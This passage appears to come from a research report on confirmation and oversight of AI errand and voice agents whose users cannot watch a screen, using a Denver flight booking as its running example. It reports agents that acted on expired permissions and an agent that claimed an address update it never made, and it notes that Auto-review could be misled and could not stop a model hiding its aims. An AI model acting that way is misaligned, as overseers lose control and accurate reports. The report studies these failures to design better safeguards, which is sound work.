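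Filters that look for risky keywords could not tell any of the pairs apart, since both actions in a pair contain the same words. A language model that saw both the user's request and the action succeeded on two of the five kinds of pair, where the request made the answer plain, and failed on the other three. One of those three concerned whether a record links the action to a real request. On that kind, the model usually erred by allowing the unauthorised action. Three stronger models also failed on it because they lacked the necessary information.

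The paper's own method checks where the request came from, what the user allowed the agent to do, and whether the record is complete. It separated all five kinds of pair. *Same Action, Different Justification* makes clear that the method depends on records the checker can trust, and that a valid record doesn't prove the content is right. For example, a driver who says "yes" to a misheard summary leaves a valid record of approving the wrong flight.

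Permission can also expire before an agent acts, which matters when a driver approves a booking on screen at home and leaves the agent to complete it later. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), researchers changed who owned a resource partway through a task without telling the agent. All five models they tested usually finished the task anyway, using actions they no longer had permission to take. The researchers' remedy checks the approval again when the action takes effect, which added less than a millisecond. For the Denver flight, such a check could confirm that the fare is still below the limit the driver set before leaving.

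### What the systems know about the user

None of these systems considers whether the user can currently check the action, and neither does *VeriOS* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025). *VeriOS* trains an agent to ask the user when it meets a sensitive action, missing information, several equally good choices or a fault such as an unexpected pop-up. The trained agent recognised the kind of situation 80% of the time, compared with 47% to 61% for existing models. It works from the instruction, the screen the agent sees and the user's earlier answers, but the user may not be looking at that screen, for example because they are driving.

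| System | Basis for stopping an action | What happens next | Does it use the user's ability to check? | Where that could enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-UI | Developer's label, proposed action, task history | User approves or refuses | No | The judge's instructions |
| CORA | Risk score and harm budget | Abort, ask or reconsider | No | The budget, plus an option to hold the step |
| SABER | Whether the step changes data | Reminder, then confirmation | No | The choice between confirming and holding |
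| VeriOS | Learned from labelled screens | Agent asks a question | No | An extra input during training |
| Path-based authorisation | Record of the user's request | Allow or block | No | A note of how the user gave approval |

Lowering CORA's budget may not make an agent cautious enough for a user who cannot look at a screen. Suppose that 60 of every 1,000 proposed steps are harmful, and that the Guardian lets 20 of them through and sends the other 40 to the user. Using the invented figures from earlier, a user with a screen catches 90% of those 40 and misses four, so 24 harmful steps go ahead. A driver who relies on speech catches 40% of them and misses 24, so 44 go ahead. CORA's formula gives the same figure in both cases because it counts only the 20 that the Guardian let through.

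If the user wants no more than 30 harmful steps per 1,000, the system meets that target when the user is at a desk but not when the user is driving. A stricter threshold can't fix this, because 36 harmful steps would still go ahead even if the Guardian sent all 60 to the driver. To meet the target, the system would need to abandon some steps, have something other than the driver check them, or hold them until the driver can look at a screen. CORA can abandon a step or have the agent reconsider it, but it can't hold one for later.

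A designer would also need to find out what the user can check. A phone connected to a car, or an agent running on smart glasses, strongly suggests how the user is getting information from the agent. It is much harder to measure how many details a particular user catches that way.

### Approvals that the approver cannot read

On 21 February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Several people, including the chief executive, Ben Zhou, had to approve the transaction. The thieves had tampered with the web page where the signers reviewed it, so the signers believed it was a routine transfer between the company's own wallets. Each signer also used a separate signing device, meant to protect against a compromised computer. The devices received the real transaction but displayed it as code that a person could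 not easily interpret, and the signers approved it.

Extra approvers help only if their mistakes are independent. If three people each had an independent 40% chance of catching an error, at least one would catch it about 78% of the time. If all three rely on the same false description, they will probably all miss it. Similarly, a user who listens to an agent's summary may not notice that the agent picked the wrong date, because the same agent wrote the summary.

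Since September 2019, the European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2018/389 has addressed part of this problem by generally requiring banks and other payment providers to make payers aware of the amount and the payee when they authenticate a remote electronic payment. The approval code works only for that amount and payee. Providers must also protect this information from tampering, including while they display it. They may skip the procedure for some payments of up to €30, which works much like a monetary threshold for caution.

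The regulation doesn't require a screen, so a provider could in principle read the amount and payee aloud, and a driver could follow two details. But hearing them would not reveal most of the mistakes in the Denver booking. For example, a ticket for Wednesday would still have the correct amount and payee if it was bought from the right airline at the expected price.

*CHEQ* (Rosenberg, White and Jennings, 2025) proposes a confirmation that covers more details and keeps the AI model from writing them. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document on the website of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. In one of its examples, an agent misunderstands a long conversation and books business class for someone who wanted coach.

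Under CHEQ, the agent sends its booking request to the airline. The airline's server recognises that the request comes from an agent and checks whether this type of purchase needs approval, for example because the user asked to approve any flight over $100. If it does, the server puts the booking on hold and sends back a link to a confirmation server, which the airline or a trusted third party could run. The user logs in there and sees the flight number, date and price that the airline received. If the user approves, the confirmation server signs the details and the airline completes the booking.

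If an agent mixed up July 4th and July 9th, as in the earlier study, the confirmation would show the date it had requested, but the user would still have to notice the mistake.

The IETF draft by Rosenberg and colleagues expired in April 2026, six months after its last revision. A newer IETF draft, *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), describes how a company could require proof that an approver's key signed one exact action before it took place. The signature would stop an agent from changing the action afterwards, but it would not show that the approver could read what they signed. The Bybit signers' approvals were also technically valid.

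CHEQ also briefly covers voice calls, in which the software handling the call fetches a plain version of the details, reads it out, listens for approval and passes the answer back. Rosenberg and colleagues say this software may run in the same place as the agent, which would weaken the separation the design depends on. They also want users to be able to tell that a confirmation comes from outside the AI model. On a screen, a different web page can signal this, but the draft doesn't explain how a driver would recognise it when the agent and the confirmation software use the same car loudspeaker.

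The airline's rules for when to ask for confirmation are the same whether the user sees or hears the request. But the confirmation server has to format the details differently for speech, so it could distinguish between them. For example, it could accept a spoken "yes" for a $200 ticket but hold a $2,000 bank transfer until the user opens the page.

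## OpenAI's watch mode, which paused when the user stopped watching

OpenAI's Operator, an agent released in January 2025, used a remote browser to order groceries, book campsites and fill in forms. On websites where a mistake could do more harm than usual, such as email services, it paused if the user stopped watching. The *Operator System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety report on the product, calls this watch mode.

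Watch mode turned on based on which website the agent was using, regardless of its task there. The agent then paused if the user became inactive or left the page. The user saw a warning that the site handled sensitive data, with two buttons, "Keep paused" and "Monitor task". The agent could continue once the user returned.

OpenAI kept watch mode when it merged Operator into ChatGPT agent that July. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), watch mode came on when the agent was browsing somewhere sensitive, such as a logged-in email or bank account, and stayed on for the rest of the task. Someone who asked the agent to find a hotel confirmation in their email and then compare flights would have had to keep watching while it compared the flights.

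Besides watch mode, OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) lists two ways Operator involved the user. Operator asked for confirmation before significant steps, such as placing an order. It also handed the browser over to the user when a site required a password or card details, and took no screenshots while the user typed.

| Safeguard | When it applied | What the user had to do | Mistakes it could stop |
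|---|---|---|---|
| Watch mode | Throughout a visit to a sensitive site | Stay active with the page open | Any that the user noticed on screen |
| Confirmation | Before an order, an email or a similar step | Approve or refuse | Any that the user noticed when asked |
| Takeover | At passwords and payment details | Type them in | The agent's own errors in that step |

All three made the agent wait if the user was away, but only watch mode covered the steps between one request and the next. This matters for email, where OpenAI worried that the agent might accidentally share private information.

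### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI first ran the model without safeguards on 100 everyday tasks. The model made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance, and the user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. In the other five, it sent an email to the wrong person, twice removed labels from many emails, set a medication reminder for the wrong date and ordered the wrong food.

OpenAI says confirmations cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. In a test of 607 tasks, the agent asked for confirmation 92% of the times it should have. When OpenAI (2025) gave Operator a newer model in May, that figure rose to 94%, and the agent asked before every financial transaction in the test.

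The test measured how often the agent asked, but not how often users then spotted the mistake. If the agent asks 92% of the time, users would have to catch about 98% of the mistakes it asks about to reduce mistakes by 90%. With the catch rates assumed earlier, mistakes would fall by 83% for a check on a screen (90% caught) and by 37% for a spoken check (40% caught).

None of the three reports gives a figure for watch mode alone. The closest evidence comes from 31 test scenarios with malicious instructions on web pages, where one attack got past the model's own defences. OpenAI notes that watch mode covered this attack, but a separate monitoring program caught it anyway.

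Watching is also expensive. If the $0.50 assumed earlier for an on-screen confirmation pays for 15 seconds of the user's attention, ten minutes of watching costs $20, and the user might as well have done the task. So watching is worthwhile only if it prevents more than $20 of expected losses that a confirmation would have missed. It could be worthwhile to prevent a leak of medical records halfway through a task, but not to prevent a wrong flight date, which the user can catch for much less at a confirmation before payment.

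### What activity in a window proves

Watch mode inferred that the user was watching if the page was open in front of them and they had recently been active. The Operator report doesn't define "inactive" or give a time limit.

The pause did not always happen. In Atlas, a browser that OpenAI launched in October 2025, the agent was supposed to stop on sensitive sites if the user moved to another tab. The programmer Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, tested this on an online banking site and on GitHub, where programmers store code. Watch mode did not turn on at either site, and the agent kept going after Willison switched to another application. This was one person's quick test just after the launch, but it means users could not count on the agent to stop at every bank.

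Willison compared watch mode to a driver-assistance system that requires hands on the wheel. A user can keep the page open while talking to someone else, just as a driver can keep their hands on the wheel while looking out of the side window. Clicking "Monitor task" shows only that the user was present at that moment. Even a user who is looking may miss an error, as one did in the pizza-order study.

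The signal can also miss users who are paying attention. Someone listening to four minutes of fare conditions may not touch anything, so a timer based on mouse movements or key presses would treat them as absent, even though they might be paying closer attention than someone scrolling through the same text. A driver using the agent by speech has no page open.

How well activity indicates attention depends on how a person follows the agent's work, as some invented figures show. Suppose users pay attention half the time, and a person using a mouse touches something in 60% of the minutes when they are watching and 20% of the minutes when they aren't. If they touch something in a given minute, the chance that they are watching rises from 50% to 75%, and if they don't, it falls to 33%. A person who only listens might touch something in 5% of minutes whether or not they are paying attention. Their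 activity would then be no evidence of attention, and an agent that paused after one minute without activity would stop in 95% of the minutes when they are listening carefully.

### What remains of watch mode

OpenAI wrote in July 2025 that it might revisit watch mode as it improved its other safeguards and learned from people's use of the agent. OpenAI has since closed ChatGPT agent. Its help page, *ChatGPT agent*, now directs users to ChatGPT Work, a newer product for long tasks, but still includes an old description of watch mode. OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026.

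ChatGPT Work has a cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer and keeps working after the user leaves the conversation. When it launched in July 2026, it opened only public pages. The original version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* said that the browser could not sign in to websites or complete payments, and that it stopped if a task required either. These limits made the user's absence less dangerous because the agent could not reach the user's inbox or bank account through the browser.

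OpenAI then removed the limit on signing in. By November 2026, according to a later version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent could work on sites where the user had signed in, and could continue after the user closed their computer or turned off their phone. The page doesn't mention watch mode. A task that runs while the user's phone is off can't require the user to watch it, so the cloud browser has no equivalent of Operator's rule.

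The agent still asks in the chat before it confirms a booking, makes a payment or does anything else that would be hard to reverse or would commit the user to something. Users can still take control of the browser from a phone or computer. They can also still watch, for instance in the desktop app, where OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains that the user and ChatGPT can see the same page.

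OpenAI's newest agents, called dots, may start work before the user has asked for anything, so nobody would be watching at the start of such a task. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives an example in which a dot finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and requests a refund once the user approves.

OpenAI now requires a stronger sign that the user is present for purchases. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment system that requires a security check for every purchase an agent makes. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reports that the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. A user who is driving would have to park before doing this. The scan shows who approved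 the purchase but doesn't show whether they read the total. Steele also reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more of the process over time.

### When nobody answers

Google's Gemini can also work while the user is busy elsewhere, operating phone apps in the background and sending notifications about its progress. It continues unless the user steps in, whereas Operator in watch mode paused when the user stopped watching. A driver who doesn't see Gemini's notifications is no better informed than if it had sent none.

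In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building business agents, an agent stops if it asks a reviewer for help and the reviewer doesn't answer in time. ChatGPT agent, by contrast, could sometimes continue if it asked the user for feedback and got none, according to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in a catalogue on an MIT website.

Whether an agent should stop or go ahead when the user doesn't answer depends on the stakes. At the earlier prices, ordering lunch without an answer has an expected loss of $1 and holding the order costs $5.60, so the agent should order. The Denver ticket is closer. If users undo half of all mistakes in time, booking has an expected loss of $5 and holding costs $6, which favours booking. But a user who has missed a question may well miss the receipt too. If such users undo only 30% of mistakes, the expected loss from booking rises to $7 and holding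 costs $6.20, so the agent should hold the ticket.

The time limit must also suit the channel. The spoken summary of the Denver flight takes 18 seconds, so a 30-second limit that starts with the first word leaves the driver 12 seconds to think and answer, perhaps while crossing a junction. It would be fairer to start the timer when the summary ends and restart it if the driver asks to hear something again. Watch mode's inactivity timer had another drawback, because users had no question to answer and might not have known it was running.

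### A second model as the reviewer

If the user isn't watching, another AI model could check the agent's actions. OpenAI has built this into Codex, its coding agent. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where by default it can read files, edit those in certain folders and run commands without internet access. To go beyond these limits it needs the user's approval, unless the user has chosen Full Access, which removes the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a third setting, released in April, in which a separate model approves or refuses these requests.

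The reviewer considers what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely effect of the action. It is supposed to stop serious or hard-to-reverse harm, such as leaked passwords or deleted data, but it may approve a risky action if the user explicitly requested it. When it refuses, it gives a reason and Codex looks for a safer way to do the task, but repeated refusals end the run.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect of Auto-review with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Codex carried out 9,280 of them in the sandbox. The other 720 would have interrupted the user under the old rules, but Auto-review approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four and asked the user about the other three. Across OpenAI's internal use, Codex stopped for human approval about 200 times less often than before.

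The researchers made up cases to see how much the reviewer would miss. In these, an overeager agent transferred data it shouldn't have, weakened security settings or did something irreversible. Auto-review refused 90.3% of these actions, which is close to the 89% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's automatic check blocked, though the two companies used different tests. Auto-review also refused 99.3% of actions caused by malicious instructions in three categories of attack. When the researchers included further categories, such as destructive deletions, it refused 90.2%, but they thought most of the missed cases weren't serious.

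The reviewer seldom blocks requests that users allow, and it approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had already approved. But if some of those users clicked "approve" without reading, agreeing with them is not always right, and the reviewer may have been right to refuse some of the other 0.9%.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security, because testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. It also can't be relied on to stop a model that deliberately hides its aims, since the model could make a harmful request look harmless or do the harm inside the sandbox, which Auto-review doesn't check. The setting is off by default in the ChatGPT desktop app, and OpenAI warns that it can make mistakes.

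### Do prompts lead users to switch protection off?

OpenAI argues for Auto-review on the grounds that asking users for approval too often makes them less safe. Trębacz and colleagues say frustrated users switch to Full Access, write rules that let too much through, or approve commands they don't understand.

The evidence that users set permissive rules comes from OpenAI's own staff. A sizable minority had allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox, and a Python program can do almost anything. One person had permanently allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the protections off. OpenAI's staff presumably know the risks better than most people, but they may also run far more commands than an ordinary user, which would give them more reason to be impatient.

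There is better evidence that people approve requests carelessly, since Anthropic's experiment and *Habituation at the Gate* both found that people approved more as they went on. Suppose the user would want to stop ten of the 720 requests in OpenAI's illustration. A person who rejected them as rarely as Anthropic's testers did would stop one or two, and probably none after many prompts. Auto-review would stop about nine at its 90.3% rate. The tests are too different for an exact comparison, but the gap is large.

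There is less evidence that prompts cause people to remove protection altogether. Trębacz and colleagues give no figure for how many users chose Full Access because of the prompts, and some may have wanted long tasks to run overnight. Anthropic's and Yu's results are about people who kept answering prompts, so they don't show how many would have turned the prompts off.

The argument is also weaker for errands than for coding. Most of Codex's requests are routine, such as fetching a web page, and the reviewer judged that about one in 100 deserved a refusal. An agent that asks only before payments and bookings might ask a few times a day, and most people would want to know about a $200 ticket. The argument applies more strongly to watch mode, which made users watch continuously even when nothing was going wrong. A user who has to watch ten minutes of browsing has a good reason to look for an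 agent without that rule.

### What the reviewer doesn't know

Auto-review judges whether a coding agent may cross a security boundary. Booking the wrong flight doesn't cross one, because the site is genuine, the user allowed the payment and no data leaks. To catch the error, the reviewer would have to compare the booking with what the user wanted.

OpenAI already uses automatic review for some decisions outside coding. When a website offers tools that ChatGPT can use directly, ChatGPT checks before each use for actions that don't match the user's request. According to OpenAI, a review model in the cloud browser looks for signs of fraud before the user signs in to a site, and users can let ChatGPT decide which new sites are safe to open. The agent still asks the user about bookings and payments. A model can judge whether a sign-in page is fake without knowing the user's plans, but it would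 need to know them to judge whether a Wednesday flight is suitable.

A reviewer might have caught some of Operator's five serious mistakes. If the user had named the recipient of the email or the date of the medication reminder, the reviewer could have seen that the action didn't match the request. If the user had asked for "my usual" from the restaurant, the reviewer would have needed a record of earlier orders, and even that wouldn't have shown whether the user had guests that night. The reviewer would also have approved a wrong date if both models had received the same misheard request.

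Suppose that 60 of 100 wrong bookings contradict something the user said, and the other 40 are wrong on a point the user never mentioned. A reviewer that catches 90% of the first group and none of the second stops 54. A driver who hears a summary and catches 40% of each group stops 40. If the reviewer checks first and the driver hears a summary of the bookings that pass, together they stop about 72. The driver would do even better if the agent asked about the unmentioned point, such as which day, and left the reviewer to compare the booking with the original request.

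With a reviewer this good, and at the earlier prices, the agent in the car would no longer need to ask for confirmation before booking the Denver ticket. The expected loss would fall from $5 to $2.30, just below the $2.50 at which a general spoken question becomes worthwhile. The agent should still wait for a screen before making the $2,000 bank transfer, because the expected loss would fall from $40 to $18.40, still well above the $9 threshold for waiting.

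## Assistants that can only speak, and what reading back catches

An automatic reviewer can compare a booking with the user's request, but an agent that works by speech may have misheard the request. Someone using a smart speaker has no screen on which to notice the mistake.

### From a guess to an order

Suppose a traveller says, "Book me the Tuesday morning flight to Denver. No, Wednesday." The agent has to recognise the words and then interpret them, for example by working out which hours count as "morning" and that "Wednesday" replaces "Tuesday". It then picks a flight, sends the order to the airline and tells the traveller what happened.

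Early in this process, the agent can revise its interpretation when the user adds something, without having to undo anything. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Voice Agents*, call the end of this stage the commitment boundary. An agent crosses it when it saves its interpretation for later use, builds a plan on it or turns it into a request that is ready to run. After that, changing the interpretation may require the agent to cancel something.

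An agent doesn't have to commit to an action as soon as the user stops speaking. Xu and colleagues say it can start reasoning before the user has finished, as long as it can discard the work. It can also keep waiting after the user stops, for instance if it isn't sure who spoke. An agent that treats every short pause as permission to act could buy a ticket for Tuesday before it hears the user say "No, Wednesday."

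Silence makes a conversation feel slow, so developers have a reason to let an agent start work before the user finishes speaking. One system in the survey predicted the end of the user's turn up to 2.56 seconds ahead, which cut the average delay before a reply by about half a second but added 28.4% in speculative computation. Wasted computation does little harm, so an agent can search for flights while the user is still talking and buy only when the request is settled. *RASSG* (2026) mentions an earlier system that processes speech as it arrives but holds sensitive actions until the user confirms them.

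Some voice agents call tools early, before the user has finished speaking. In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) played 100 recordings of 12 people to six voice systems that could search for flights, book tickets and change payment settings in a simulation. Grok called a tool early in 41.6% of cases and GPT-Realtime in 10.8%. These figures don't separate searches, which are harmless, from bookings.

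### When the user changes their mind

OpenAI's guide to testing voice agents uses the example of a caller who asks for a restaurant booking on August 7 and immediately says "sorry, August 6". To pass, the agent must make exactly one reservation, for August 6, and confirm it only after the booking succeeds. The test checks the booking system as well as the agent's reply.

Voice agents handled such corrections poorly in early 2026. About a fifth of Lin and colleagues' recordings contained one. GPT-Realtime completed 59% of those tasks, and a system that transcribed the speech before passing it to an older text model completed 18%. So few recordings had corrections that one more success would raise a score by about five points. A system also failed if it got any other detail wrong, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean it kept the old date or destination.

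A correction can also come after the agent has started work. *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial voice agents, the newest from October 2026. A simulated user made five requests and withdrew one while the agent was working on them. Over 20 such conversations each, four of the agents left the withdrawn item out of their reports 85% to 95% of the time, but OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 did so only 40% of the time. The score depends on what the agent reported, so an agent could pass by not mentioning a task it had carried out anyway. This is harmless if the task was to check the weather, but much worse if it was to buy a ticket.

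*Jarvis* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prevent outdated actions. The software gives every task a version number and creates a new version when the user changes a request. Just before an action runs, it checks that the plan still fits the latest conversation. The researchers ran 80 scripted conversations three times each, with corrections, cancellations and interruptions at awkward moments. The full system never carried out an outdated action, but without the check on plans, it did so in 72 of the 240 runs.

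The scripts told the software what each correction meant, so these runs show only that the check works once the agent has understood the user. In another test, Wang and colleagues used a fast model to interpret the change, and it stopped the old task in time in 150 of 224 cases. Two general-purpose language models did so in 77 and 9 cases, mainly because they took longer to decide. The old tasks had between 0.25 and 3 seconds left to run, and the fast model stopped 79% of those with 0.75 seconds left. So a late "No, Wednesday" is much more likely to take effect if the agent pauses for a second or two before paying.

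### How often voice agents get the task right

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), a widely used test of voice agents, has 278 customer-service tasks, of which 114 are in retail, 50 in air travel and 114 in telecoms. A simulated customer phones to change a flight, return a purchase or sort out a phone plan. The agent passes if the company's database ends up in the right state and the customer has received the necessary information.

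The researchers tested voice models that OpenAI, Google and xAI released between December 2025 and February 2026. The models completed 31% to 51% of the tasks in clean audio, and 26% to 38% with background noise, varied accents and interruptions. GPT-5 completed 85% of the same tasks in text.

Many calls failed at the identity check because the agent misheard a name or email address, even when the customer spelled it out. An errand agent that already has the user's details would avoid this problem. But other calls failed because the agent reasoned badly or forgot the second half of a request.

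Scores have risen quickly since then. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reports that the best score rose from 30% for a model released in August 2025 to 67% about eight months later. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) announced a voice model that handles the conversation and passes harder work to a text model. Wang and colleagues list its score as 81.7% when paired with GPT-6 Astra, and He and colleagues cite 84.7% on the English tasks. These scores are probably comparable with the earlier 26% to 38%, because the public leaderboard lists OpenAI's older GPT-Realtime 1.5 at 35%, which matches its result in noisy audio. On these tasks, voice agents now score almost as high as GPT-5 did in text.

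Voice assistants do much worse on longer calls. In *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026), simulated customers phoned an electricity company with two to four requests each, in combinations the researchers chose for their difficulty. The best of 14 voice systems, Grok Voice, completed 44.7% of the calls, and GPT-Live-1 completed 39.2%. Across all the systems, the completion rate was 38.7% in quiet conditions and 8.6% with a television in the background. Some agents answered the broadcast or mistook it for the caller.

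None of these figures is the probability of error, p, for the Denver ticket. Booking one flight for a known user is easier than handling four billing requests from a stranger. The television result is more relevant to errands, since many smart speakers are in the same room as a television.

### What "done" tells the listener

After the purchase, a user with no screen can rely only on the agent's report. In the study by Meyer and colleagues, the simulated caller considered 2,072 calls successful, but 1,122 (54.2%) had failed. The caller heard assurances such as "your payment is recorded" and could not check whether the agent had recorded the right amount. Some of these calls failed for other reasons, such as the agent leaving out a figure it should have mentioned. Even so, the agents made all the required account changes correctly in only 54.8% of the graded calls.

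Sometimes an agent reports an action it never took. In one of the failed calls that Ray and colleagues examined, the agent told the customer "I've updated your shipping address" without having used any tool.

Xu and colleagues distinguish several things an agent could mean by "done". The agent may have sent an order, the airline may have accepted it, and the resulting ticket may match the user's request. An agent that reports success right after sending the order has confirmed only that it sent it. To confirm that the ticket matches the request, it would have to retrieve the ticket from the airline and compare the date, name and price. A separate program could make the comparison.

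The source of the report also affects r, the user's chance of undoing a mistake in time. The earlier calculation for the Denver ticket assumed that users undo half of all mistakes, which gave an expected loss of $5. But if the agent books Thursday and says "You're booked for Tuesday" because the user asked for Tuesday, the user has no reason to cancel. If users undo no mistakes in time, the expected loss is $10. A spoken question then costs $7 in total and waiting for a screen costs $6.50, so the agent should wait. Waiting could be unnecessary if the agent reads the date from the ticket itself.

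*Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026), a report on a voice model, describes test conversations in which the agent must read back the details and get explicit confirmation before it makes a change, then truthfully report the new booking reference and expiry time.

The user also has to hear the whole report. In a study by He and colleagues, a simulated user interrupted a five-item report with a question. All five agents answered the question, but on average they returned to the report only 49% of the time, despite instructions to do so. GPT-Live-1 left out 7% of the items, and the other four left out 40% to 80%. In the Denver summary, "non-refundable" comes near the end, so a traveller who interrupts to ask about baggage might say "yes" without ever hearing it.

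The *Jarvis* software records how much of each message has played. In 36 of 240 test runs without that record, the software counted a message as delivered although the user had not heard all of it. An agent with this information could refuse to accept a "yes" until it has read out the refund terms, though it still wouldn't know whether the user was listening.

### Alexa's dollhouses

In January 2017, a television presenter in San Diego described how a six-year-old girl in Texas had ordered a dollhouse through Alexa, the assistant in Amazon's Echo speakers. The presenter said "Alexa ordered me a dollhouse" on air, and viewers told the station that their own speakers had then tried to order one.

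Amazon responded that Alexa bought nothing until someone confirmed the order with a "yes". Customers could also turn off voice purchasing or require a spoken four-digit code for each purchase. Asking for a "yes" protects fairly well against orders triggered by a television, which is unlikely to answer the question, but less well against a child who wants a dollhouse. The code helps with the child only if the child hasn't overheard it.

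Neither safeguard does much to stop a misheard order, because an adult who knows the code can approve the wrong dollhouse as easily as the right one. Customers can at least return physical goods fairly cheaply, and Amazon offered free returns for accidental voice orders. But Alexa+, the successor Amazon announced in 2025, can also book restaurant tables and rides, and a user can't return a ride they have already taken.

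Xu and colleagues distinguish recognising a speaker from knowing that the speaker has permission to make a request. The agent must also judge whether the words were meant for it. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can choose the right tool even when it should not act.

This applies to the confirmation too. Ray and colleagues measured how often the agents correctly ignored coughs, murmurs such as "mm-hmm", and remarks to other people. The models from Google and xAI did so a little over half the time, and OpenAI's only 6% of the time. The study counted unwanted pauses and replies, so it doesn't show that any agent took a murmur for approval. But an agent that reacts to nearly every such sound needs a clearer signal than "mm-hmm" before it spends $200. It could ask for a phrase such as "book it", which people seldom say by accident.

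### Asking, or announcing and waiting

With an explicit confirmation, such as "Shall I book it?", the agent does nothing until the user answers, so silence counts as a refusal. With an implicit confirmation, such as "Booking Tuesday at nine", the agent says what it is about to do and goes ahead unless the user objects. This saves the user a reply, but silence then counts as approval, even if noise kept the user from hearing the agent.

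An implicit confirmation is useful only if the agent pauses before it commits. If it has already paid when it says "Booking Tuesday at nine", the user can correct a mistake only by undoing the purchase.

The earlier prices can show where each type belongs. An explicit spoken question costs $1 and exposes 40% of errors. Suppose an implicit confirmation costs only $0.25, because the user need not answer, but exposes 20%, because people are slower to interrupt than to answer a question. If x is the expected loss from acting without asking, the total losses are:

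- acting without asking: x
- implicit confirmation: 0.25 + 0.8x
- explicit confirmation: 1 + 0.6x

With these invented figures, implicit confirmation is better than acting silently when the expected loss, x, is above $1.25, and explicit confirmation is best above $3.75. The agent should therefore announce an order with an expected loss of $2 and pause briefly, but ask about the Denver ticket, which has an expected loss of $5. Implicit confirmation lets the agent check purchases that are too small to justify a question.

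Both types catch an error only if they include the detail that is wrong. "Shall I book it?" gives the user nothing to check, while "Shall I book Tuesday at nine, for two hundred dollars, non-refundable?" gives them four details to check. The agent should take these details from the order it is about to send, because its account of its own work may be wrong, as in the mix-up between July 4th and July 9th.

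| What goes wrong | Purchase code | Read-back of the request | Read-back of the order | Check of the finished ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A child places the order | Stops it, unless the child knows the code | No help if the child says "yes" | No help if the child says "yes" | No help |
| The agent mishears the day | No help | Catches it if the user notices | Catches it if the user notices | No help if it compares the ticket with the misheard request |
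| The agent selects the wrong day on the site | No help | No help | Catches it if the user notices | Catches it, but after payment |
| The airline rejects the payment | No help | No help | No help | Catches it |

### Read-back between trained people

Hospitals and air traffic control have relied on reading back for decades. The person who receives a message repeats it, and the sender listens for differences. An errand agent should likewise repeat the user's request so the user can check it.

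In *Improving Patient Safety by Repeating (Read-Back) Telephone Reports of Critical Information*, Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues (2004) studied 822 calls in which laboratory staff phoned through test results and asked the recipient to repeat the patient's name, the test and the result. The staff found 29 errors (3.5%), including wrong names and wrong results, and could correct them during the call. The count also included people who refused to repeat the message, so the share of misheard messages was somewhat lower.

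The study counted the errors that reading back exposed but could not count wrong results that neither person noticed, so it gives no figure for d, the share of errors that a check catches. It does show that mishearing is common enough to matter even when both people know the vocabulary and one of them can write the message down.

Air traffic control has lower error rates. In *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (1993), Kim Cardosi examined recordings from US control centres with 5,032 messages from controllers to pilots, including 3,576 clearances, such as instructions to change height or radio frequency. Fewer than 1% of the messages led to a communication error. Controllers left some wrong read-backs uncorrected, which is called a hearback error in aviation.

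These rates stay low because pilots and controllers use standard phrases, they expect a read-back after each clearance, and the controller knows that catching a wrong one is part of the job. A person ordering a flight from the kitchen has no such training. They may treat the read-back as a formality, as people do with permission prompts on a screen, and say "yes" before it ends. So neither study supports a high catch rate for errand agents, and the 40% used in this report's examples is still a guess.

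The format of the exchange does transfer. Short messages with few details suit an untrained listener as well as a pilot, and an agent can read back the day, the price and the refund terms in one sentence. It can also say the same detail in two ways. For spoken prescriptions, the US National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention recommends saying a dose of 50 as "fifty" and then "five zero", because "fifty" sounds like "fifteen". Likewise, an agent that says "Tuesday, December the eighth" gives a traveller two chances to notice that it misheard "Thursday".

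An agent can also catch a mishearing without relying on the user to notice it. If it heard "Tuesday", it can ask, "Which day was that?" and detect the mismatch when the user answers "Thursday". The user has to say a few more words than "yes", and the check fails if the agent mishears the day the same way twice. But a distracted user can answer the question correctly without remembering or comparing anything.

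### Drugs that doctors may not order by voice

Hospitals don't rely on reading back for everything. The same council says staff should never accept spoken orders for chemotherapy drugs. These drugs have a narrow margin between a useful dose and a dangerous one, and doctors rarely need to start them in an emergency. The earlier calculation favours waiting in cases like this, where the stakes are high and a short delay does little harm.

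The 2016 safety standards of the American Society of Clinical Oncology and the Oncology Nursing Society allow spoken chemotherapy orders only to hold or stop treatment. If a nurse mishears an order and stops treatment by mistake, the patient usually loses some time, whereas starting treatment at a misheard dose may kill the patient.

An errand agent could follow the same rule. When the user says "stop", it should stop at once, without asking "Are you sure?", and accept the word from anyone in the room. If it has misheard, the user can tell it to continue. Starting a $2,000 bank transfer would require a screen, even if the user clearly says "yes".

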